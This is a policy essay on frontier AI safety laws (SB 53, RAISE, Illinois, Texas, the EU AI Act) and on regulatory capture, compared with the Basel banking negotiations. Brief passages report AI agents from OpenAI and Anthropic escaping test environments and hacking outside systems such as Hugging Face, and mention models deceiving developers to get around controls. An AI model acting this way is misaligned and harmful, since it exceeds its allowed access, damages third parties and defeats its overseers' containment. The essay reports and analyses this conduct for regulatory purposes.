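| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the Code keep a framework and send in every update | The EU's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
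| Texas, AI governance act | No duty to adopt a framework, but following one can be a defence | The attorney general | January 2026 | $200,000 for a violation that a company can't cure |

The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Another is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so SB 53 also requires developers to disclose their use of these standards. Developers may not make false or misleading statements about how well they follow their frameworks, and may not punish employees who report violations.

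SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. Google would probably have broken this rule with Gemini 2.5 Pro if the law had existed in March 2025 and the model was large enough. The law makes no general exception for experimental versions. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption would be hard to claim for a model open to the public.

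The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, with a few additions. A framework must describe the developer's approach "in detail". The law puts a new office in charge, within the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. That office can write further rules on reporting and publication, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to require much more.

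Illinois went further on verification. Its House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit by someone who has no financial interest in the developer and has access to unredacted documents. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result, and must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and similar matters. This removes some weaknesses of voluntary assessment, since a developer can't refuse the audit or suppress the whole report. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and doesn't assess whether the framework is any good.

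Few firms may be qualified to do the work by 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

The Texas law covers AI systems in general. A company can avoid liability for a violation that it finds itself, for example through testing, if it substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks, according to Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*. It also has 60 days to fix a violation. The compliance defence rewards companies for looking for their own violations, but gives them no reason to follow a standard on risks that the law doesn't otherwise cover.

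In Europe, the AI Act turned earlier soft law into binding rules. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. Developers that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance in some other way. Zhu reports that signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

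The penalties differ enormously. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the highest EU fine is

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

In California, the same developer risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, although SB 53 has no rule for deciding whether a month of skipped tests is one violation or thirty. If following its own framework meant a delay that cost the developer $100 million, a single fine would hardly affect its decision. California's legislature cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also cut its maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

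### What Washington has done

The federal government still relies on voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to submit unreleased models for a security review. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, but the final order allows 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Liu notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence for developing a model. A developer that refuses the review breaks no law, and a president can cancel the order alone.

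The order could still become binding, as NIST's cybersecurity framework did. Federal agencies buy a good deal of AI, and the government could require the review for any model they buy. That would affect only developers that want federal contracts.

Congress had passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). The bills are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

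None of these would override stronger state laws, but a bipartisan draft from June would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress passed a law like the June draft, it could remove the state duties before the first Illinois audit.

### The life of one sentence

The limit on dishonesty that xAI dropped from its framework shows how these laws work in practice. In August 2025, xAI voluntarily promised to deploy only models that were dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. If it had then released a model that was dishonest 55% of the time, it would have faced criticism, but no safety regulator could have fined it for breaking its framework.

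xAI kept the sentence in the version it published on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. From 1 January, releasing the same model would have broken a framework that California law required xAI to follow. The attorney general could have sued for up to $1 million.

On 30 June 2026, xAI replaced the limit with general wording about whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable, with a margin of security. xAI could now release the model if it judged the risk acceptable. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework in this way and only requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, in this case by 30 July.

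Zhu, who collected the frameworks in September, found no explanation of the revision from xAI. SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", but if the revision was one and xAI published no justification elsewhere, xAI broke this duty. The company could have complied by publishing a paragraph on why it preferred the new wording.

| | Releasing the model while the limit stands | Replacing the limit | Not explaining the replacement |
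|---|---|---|---|
| California | Violation | Allowed | Violation, if the change is material |
| New York, from 2027 | Violation | Allowed | Violation, if the change is material |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Violation, which the auditor should report | Allowed | Violation if the change is material, which the auditor should report |
| EU | Possible violation | Allowed if the new criteria still meet the Act's duties | Breach of the Code, for a signatory |
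| Texas | No violation of a framework duty | Allowed | No duty to explain |

Of the laws in the table, only the EU's might prohibit the weakening itself. The AI Office could argue that the new criteria are too loose for xAI to meet its duty to reduce severe risks. To do so, it would have to decide how much dishonesty is acceptable, a judgement the American laws leave to the company.

xAI probably wrote the new wording with European rules in mind, since "systemic risk" is the EU Act's term. The revision made the framework look more like a compliance document, but it also removed a number that outsiders could check.

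### What companies did once the duties applied

The clearest change is in the documents. Anthropic published the first version of a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. This closely follows the law, except that the law doesn't require a changelog. Anthropic had revised the framework three times by the end of July 2026, but Zhu found that it had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them.

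xAI's revision of December 2025 also fits the deadline. Zhu counted four material changes to existing commitments, of which three strengthened them, and five new commitments. Six months later, 24 of 34 changes to existing commitments weakened them. So xAI improved its framework slightly just before the law applied and loosened it considerably once it did. These are only two revisions by one company, but they are a reason not to treat a burst of activity before a deadline as a lasting change.

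A legal minimum can also lead a developer to weaken a stricter voluntary promise. In February 2026, Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU Code require a review at least once a year, so the new schedule complies, but in this case the legal duty seems to have led to fewer reviews than the voluntary promise would have.

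Developers also don't appear to have become more open about revisions. In the three pre-2026 revisions Zhu traced that came with an explanation, companies failed to fully announce 60% of material changes, compared with 67% in the five from 2026. The sample is too small to show that the law made things worse, and different companies revised their frameworks in each period, but a large improvement should still have been visible.

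Incident reports would be better evidence of conduct, but the public can't read them. California exempts them from its public records law. Its emergency office will start publishing yearly summaries, without companies' names, in 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A model's escape counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The legislature narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the State Assembly's analysis. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, nobody was reported injured, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report the incident to California.

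On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

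An investigation would show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, and that alone would distinguish the Act from the Seoul commitments. It would not yet show that either company contains its agents better. It could even discourage companies from disclosing escapes if they conclude that the Commission investigates only those that do. Requiring companies to report every escape, and penalizing them more for hiding one than for having one, would reduce that risk.

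### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Suppose one developer promises 1,000 hours of outside testing before each release and arranges 900, while another promises "appropriate" testing and arranges 50 hours. Under a publish-and-follow law, only the first has clearly broken its framework, although it did eighteen times as much testing. A company's lawyers will therefore advise it to promise less.

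Developers were already removing numbers from their thresholds before these laws applied. One Google DeepMind threshold was AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024 rates. In 2025 the company changed this to progress substantially accelerating "from historical rates". Legal liability gives companies another reason to remove numbers.

A company can also keep two documents, making modest promises in the one it writes for regulators and ambitious ones in a policy it calls voluntary. Anthropic has both a compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it revised the policy in February 2026, it removed detailed plans for security audits, leaving only a more general statement about independent reviews in the compliance framework. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a court might treat both documents as parts of a single framework. Until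 a court decides, a company that wants to limit its liability has a reason to keep them separate.

Supporters of these laws can answer that a framework can't be entirely empty, because a developer has to cover all ten subjects and the attorney general can sue if the document doesn't comply. Three of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 had no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, an omission that would be hard to defend under SB 53. But California's list leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks nobody can contain, so a developer can comply without saying when it would stop.

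Another answer is that lawmakers had no better starting point than companies' own promises. In 2025 nobody could have set a numerical requirement for AI as well founded as the Basel capital ratio, which was itself partly a political compromise. Published frameworks show regulators what companies can do, and New York's new office can use them to write more precise reporting rules. This is a good reason to begin with companies' promises, but it weakens each year that regulators add no requirements of their own.

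Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. This would take little work, since a company knows what it has edited. xAI could still remove its limit, but it would have to say that it had done so. Under the present rule, a company can comply while giving only a general reason for a revision, without mentioning the promise it dropped.

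None of these answers removes the advantage of promising less. A law can remove it only if some requirements don't depend on the company's wording, just as the Basel minimum doesn't depend on what a bank considers prudent. For example, a legislature could forbid the release of a frontier model until an independent tester with full access had repeated the developer's tests for biological and cyber risks. The developer would then have to wait for the result, however vaguely it had described its own testing.

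## Regulatory capture in the writing of standards

Even when a legal requirement doesn't depend on a company's own wording, the companies it will bind usually try to influence the text. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes a rule, or its enforcement, to serve itself at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that regulation is often designed mainly to benefit the industry it covers. The resulting rule can be weak, or it can be strict in a way that keeps competitors out.

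### Telling capture from agreement

A regulator may side with a bank because the bank made a good argument in a public consultation, because only the bank has the relevant data, or because the regulator had independently reached the same view. To an outsider these cases look just like capture: the bank objects to a proposal, and then the regulator objects too. Researchers need further evidence to tell them apart:

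| Explanation | Why the regulator sides with the bank | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultation | The bank's argument is good | The same argument works as well when a small bank or a charity makes it |
| Reliance on expertise | Only the bank has the data | The regulator changes position when independent data contradict the bank |
| Honest agreement | Both reach the same view separately | The regulator held the view before the bank expressed it |
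| National interest | The bank's losses would hurt the country | Support is stronger where the bank matters more to the economy |
| Capture | The regulator puts the bank's interests above the public's | The same argument works better when it comes from the bank, especially on officials with ties to it |

Capture also requires that the public be worse off. This is often the hardest part to show, because one has to know which rule would have served the public better.

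### Leaked positions from Basel

The Basel Committee publishes banks' comments on its proposals but keeps its members' negotiating positions secret, and it has never taken a formal vote. However, the trade publication Risk.net reported many of the positions, probably because of leaks from the Committee's working groups.

Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, used these reports, along with parliamentary records, testimony and speeches, to reconstruct positions on 30 issues in Basel II and Basel III. They covered regulators from Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, and added the EU for Basel III. That gave them 172 positions, which they compared with the comments of the largest bank in each place:

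| | Regulator opposed the rule | Regulator did not | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bank did not oppose the rule | 0 | 53 | 0% |
| Largest bank opposed it, and so did its foreign rivals | 8 | 75 | 10% |
| Largest bank opposed it more than its foreign rivals did | 28 | 8 | 78% |

Regulators never opposed a rule that their largest bank accepted. But when the bank objected, they did not join it in 83 of 119 cases (70%). They mostly took the bank's side when it stood to lose more than its foreign competitors.

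The main statistical model is, in simplified form:

regulator's opposition = δ × bank's opposition + country average + issue average

The bank's opposition is scored 0 if the bank is neutral, 1 if it objects to parts of the rule and 2 if it objects to the core. The averages account for regulators that object to everything and for rules that everybody dislikes. The estimate of δ is 0.30, so each step up in the bank's opposition makes the regulator 30 percentage points more likely to oppose the rule. The increase is 45 points on issues that divided the largest banks of different countries, but only 8 points on other issues, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

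Smaller banks had no such effect. Their positions correlate with the regulators' positions only because small and large banks often agree. Once the model includes the largest bank's position, the effect of smaller banks falls to about zero.

Haselmann and colleagues assumed that a regulator did not oppose a rule if they found no report of its position. Risk.net's readers work in finance, so its reporters may have paid more attention to disputes that big banks cared about. Some regulators may have objected to other rules without anyone reporting it, which would make regulators look closer to their largest banks than they were.

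### The German reversal on the output floor

Output floors limit how much banks can save by using their own risk models. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, who headed banking supervision at Germany's central bank, called them "a reasonable approach". In November 2016 he named preventing such a floor as one of Germany's two main aims in the coming negotiations. Haselmann and colleagues think German regulators changed their position to help the country's largest bank, which might otherwise have fallen short of capital.

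Dombret could also have learned something in between. The Committee had consulted banks on the details, and German officials may have concluded that the floor would penalise safe loans. In any case, the Committee agreed on a floor in 2017, against Germany's wishes.

To see whether such changes were typical, Haselmann and colleagues analysed about 1,500 speeches that regulators gave between 2009 and 2016. Software picked out the sentences about regulation and measured their tone:

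tone = (positive words − negative words) / all words

A 1,000-word passage with 20 positive and 35 negative words scores −1.5% for tone. After the Committee published a proposal that a country's largest bank opposed, that country's regulators became about 5 percentage points less likely to speak favourably about regulation. Their tone on subjects such as growth and inflation did not change, so a general turn towards pessimism can't explain the result.

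*Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), the slides for a conference talk given a year later, has the same main results for negotiating positions. The slides put the change in tone at 9 to 10 points for proposals that divided the largest banks. They also include an example that shows the limits of counting words. Andrew Bailey, a British regulator, first rejected the claim that higher capital standards damage lending, then, after a consultation, rejected the claim that banks still needed much more capital. The second statement sounds less favourable to regulation, but the two are consistent.

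### Does this amount to capture?

The Committee expects its members to promote global financial stability and not only national interests. In *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, a discussion of an early draft, Koetter (2021) summed up the research question as whether regulators pursue national interests anyway, and why. Haselmann and colleagues lean towards capture as the explanation, for two reasons.

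Regulators followed their largest bank just as closely in countries where small banks have a larger share of the market. If they were protecting the national economy, we would expect them to listen more to small banks there. This is fairly weak evidence of capture. The collapse of one huge bank can do more damage than the failure of many small ones, so a regulator who cared only about stability might still give the huge bank priority. There are also very few countries to compare.

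The other reason is that, on issues that divided the largest banks, regulators who had spent more than five years at a large bank followed the banks more closely in their speeches. On these issues, a one-standard-deviation increase in the home bank's support made a favourable speech 3.9 percentage points more likely among these former bankers and 1.6 points more likely among other regulators. Across all issues, the two groups did not differ significantly. Nobody has tested whether former bankers also took different positions in the negotiations.

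Hoshi (2023), in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"*, suggests a more innocent explanation than capture. Nobody knows exactly what a proposed rule will do, so regulators and banks both look for information, find much the same facts and separately decide to oppose it. Regulators who used to be bankers might simply understand the banks' arguments better. Hoshi proposes testing this with an experimental survey. For example, researchers could show regulators an estimate of a rule's cost and tell half of them that it came from their largest bank and half that it came from a university. If the first group found the estimate more convincing, shared information could not be the whole explanation.

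Shared information also doesn't easily explain the difference between 78% and 10%. When a rule hurts every large bank, there is plenty of information about its costs, yet regulators rarely opposed such rules. They seem to have cared about their bank's competitive position against foreign rivals. But a regulator might sincerely believe that a competitive national bank is good for the country, and Haselmann and colleagues accept that they can't clearly separate the motives. Their study is good evidence that regulators defended their largest banks, but much weaker evidence that they did so at the public's expense.

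### What unanimity did to the proposals

Because every member has to agree, a single regulator can hold up a rule. The Committee weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals. The published estimates imply that these were all eight of the proposals that divided the largest banks and three of the other 22. American and British regulators resisted rules that would hurt their investment banks, while European regulators blocked many increases in capital requirements.

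Deciding whether a proposal was weakened takes some judgement. Haselmann and colleagues classify the Liquidity Coverage Ratio as passing almost unchanged. Yet in January 2013, before the rule took effect, the Committee let banks count more kinds of assets towards it and gave them until 2019 to meet it in full. The sample has only 30 proposals, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the results.

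Hoshi also questions whether weakening a proposal is always bad. An output floor protects against models that understate risk, but its standard weights treat quite different loans alike, which gives banks a reason to choose the riskiest loans in each category. If all banks follow the same rule, they may all make the same mistake. On this view, requiring unanimity protects countries whose banks work differently, and regulators who have agreed to a rule are more likely to apply it seriously at home.

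### Who lobbied the Basel Committee

Between 2010 and 2014, while the Committee was working on Basel III, firms and other organisations outside government sent it 1,494 comments. International financial associations sent nearly 40% of them. Only 143 individual banks and similar firms took part, fewer than one in 200 of the world's banks. They were mostly among the richest 10% of banks and the 1% with the most foreign subsidiaries.

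Banks that faced stricter capital rules at home were also more likely to lobby, even after accounting for their wealth. Banks in countries that had not yet adopted Basel II would have had to change the most, but they were no more likely to lobby than others. This suggests that many of the lobbyists wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules as they did, and were not just trying to keep standards low.

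These figures show who commented but not what they asked for. Haselmann and colleagues read the comments of the largest banks in their sample and found none that favoured any of the proposed rules. That seems to contradict the idea that banks wanted strict rules to bind their rivals.

Both findings can be true, because a bank may prefer no rule at all but, if there has to be one, want it to apply to everyone. Its comment would count as opposition although it also asked for equal treatment. What a bank wants depends on what the rule does to its competitors:

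net benefit to the bank = *s* × *R* − *C*

Here *C* is what the rule costs the bank, *R* is what it costs its rivals, and *s* is the share of the rivals' loss that the bank gains in new business. If *s* is 0.4, three proposals could work out as follows:

| | Cost to the bank (*C*) | Cost to its rivals (*R*) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that the bank already has to meet at home | 0 | 10 | +4 |
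| A new rule that costs everyone the same | 10 | 10 | −6 |
| A rule that hits only this bank's line of business | 10 | 0 | −10 |

A bank gains from a rule it already meets, so it has a reason to want the Committee to impose that rule on others. It fights hardest against a rule that hurts only its own business, and regulators were most likely to side with their bank on such rules.

Large firms can also gain from rules that cost every firm the same amount, because a small firm has less income to pay for them. European regulators opposed limits on the risk models that the largest banks use, but they did not oppose all of Basel III's strict disclosure rules, which burden small banks more. Small German and French banks supported tougher treatment of the models because they thought the models gave large banks an unfair advantage.

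### Influence on the rules for AI

Banking regulators propose standards and banks comment on them. In frontier AI, three developers wrote the first safety frameworks, and the state laws that now require frameworks still leave most of their content to each company.

Reliance on expertise is a plausible explanation, for now, of why legislators let companies choose their own limits. If legislators still do so years later, despite good independent evidence that those limits are too loose, capture will become the better explanation.

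The EU gave developers less control over the drafting of its Code of Practice. Independent experts chaired the working groups in 2024 and 2025, and roughly a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups could take part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them an advantage over the other participants. After the final text appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal suggests the Code was stricter than at least one leading developer wanted, but companies may still have weakened it during drafting. Researchers could check by comparing the successive drafts with each company's requests.

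Large developers benefited when California and New York cut the maximum fines in their frontier AI laws, but that does not prove they caused the cuts, since legislators also needed votes and a governor's signature. Both laws also exempt smaller companies from most duties, which a large developer trying to keep out small competitors would have wanted them to bear.

Companies and investors also spend money on elections, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Some developers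 may therefore be spending money to prevent laws that suit others.

People move in both directions between AI companies and government institutes. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, joined Anthropic in 2025. The banking evidence is a reason to watch these moves, but nobody has tested whether former AI company staff are more lenient toward developers. The British institute has published some results that developers are unlikely to have welcomed, such as those on cheating.

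The risk of capture is more obvious in the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, through which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would write the standards they have to meet.

### Sacks's charge against Amodei

Dario Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 would put outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development into law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many businesses that build small custom models.

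Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a tenth of California's threshold, and Sacks warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

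Whether fixed costs keep out competitors depends on which companies have to pay them. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, the burden on companies of different sizes would be:

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $40 million | 50% |

A law with a $500 million revenue threshold would spare the smallest of these companies. A threshold based only on the amount of computing used in training might spare that company today but not for long, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If a training run costs $40 million now and the price halves three times, the same run will cost $5 million. Sacks therefore has a good point about thresholds. However, a company exempted for its low revenue can still release a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly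 those that people can download and modify.

Amodei had addressed the accusation in general terms before Sacks attacked the November plan. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this led people to accuse it of capture. In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic had also started working with embedded evaluators before any law required it. A company that accepts a cost before its rivals have to is probably not acting only to burden them. However, evaluators cost Anthropic little compared with its revenue, so working with them does not show how much it would give up.

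Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wanted regulation but opposed leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, than on a system of official approval. But liability can favour large companies too, because they can survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a start-up. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and start-ups would benefit from avoiding fixed costs, but having an interest in the outcome doesn't make either man's argument wrong.

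It is more useful to judge the plan one part at a time. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow down leading developers, including Anthropic, and hardly affect a start-up that trains no frontier models, but it could still help Anthropic stay ahead of its closest rivals. The objection about fixed costs applies better to testing and audits, and a clear exemption for small companies without dangerous models would answer most of it. If Anthropic opposed such an exemption, or stopped supporting the plan once it fell behind, Sacks's explanation would look much stronger.

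A company that seeks a law in its favour may not get it, and Anthropic so far has little to show for its efforts in Congress. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the September essay. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly saw them as a political liability.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

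If each of the Basel Committee's 28 jurisdictions had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would pass about 24% of the time (0.95²⁸) under a unanimity rule. If the Committee could overrule up to five objections, it would pass more than 99% of the time. Real objections are not independent, but the example shows how much power unanimity gives to a few members.

Haselmann and colleagues suggest considering other voting rules, and cite a theoretical paper by Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe (2018). Under that paper's system, members can vote for a proposal, vote against it or veto it. The proposal passes if it has a majority and no veto, so a member can express doubts without blocking it. This would help with honest disagreement, but a captured regulator could still use the veto.

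Abolishing the veto would probably produce stricter standards, but a regulator that lost the vote could decline to apply them at home. Even unanimous agreement does not guarantee adoption. For example, industry opposition effectively blocked the American Basel III proposal of 2023, according to the essay *Basel Endgame*.

The lobbying figures show that wealth largely determines which banks take part, and public-interest groups have far less money than banks. The EU has helped to fund one such group, Finance Watch, which began in 2011 as a counterweight to the financial lobby. Funding lets a group hire experts and answer long technical proposals, but it does not guarantee influence. Small banks commented on the Basel proposals and had no measurable effect of their own on regulators. In AI, a grant would probably achieve more if it came with access to models, so that the group could contribute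 new test results as well as opinions.

Many governments make officials wait before taking a job in the industry they regulated. The evidence from speeches concerns regulators who had previously worked at banks, so a waiting period for departing officials would not address their earlier ties to the industry. A government could instead keep officials out of decisions about a former employer and mix industry experts with people from other backgrounds. A complete ban on hiring from AI companies would leave public institutes short of people who know how frontier developers work.

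**Published negotiating positions.** Without the leaks to Risk.net, researchers could hardly have compared regulators' positions with those of their banks. Publishing the positions would make such comparisons routine, but it might not change what regulators do. Dombret announced the German reversal publicly, and defending a national bank may well make a regulator popular at home. Publication could also make compromise harder for members, or push the real bargaining into private.

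A government drafting AI rules could publish every company's comments on each draft and explain why it accepted or rejected them. Researchers could then check whether it accepted the same argument more often from the largest developers than from others.
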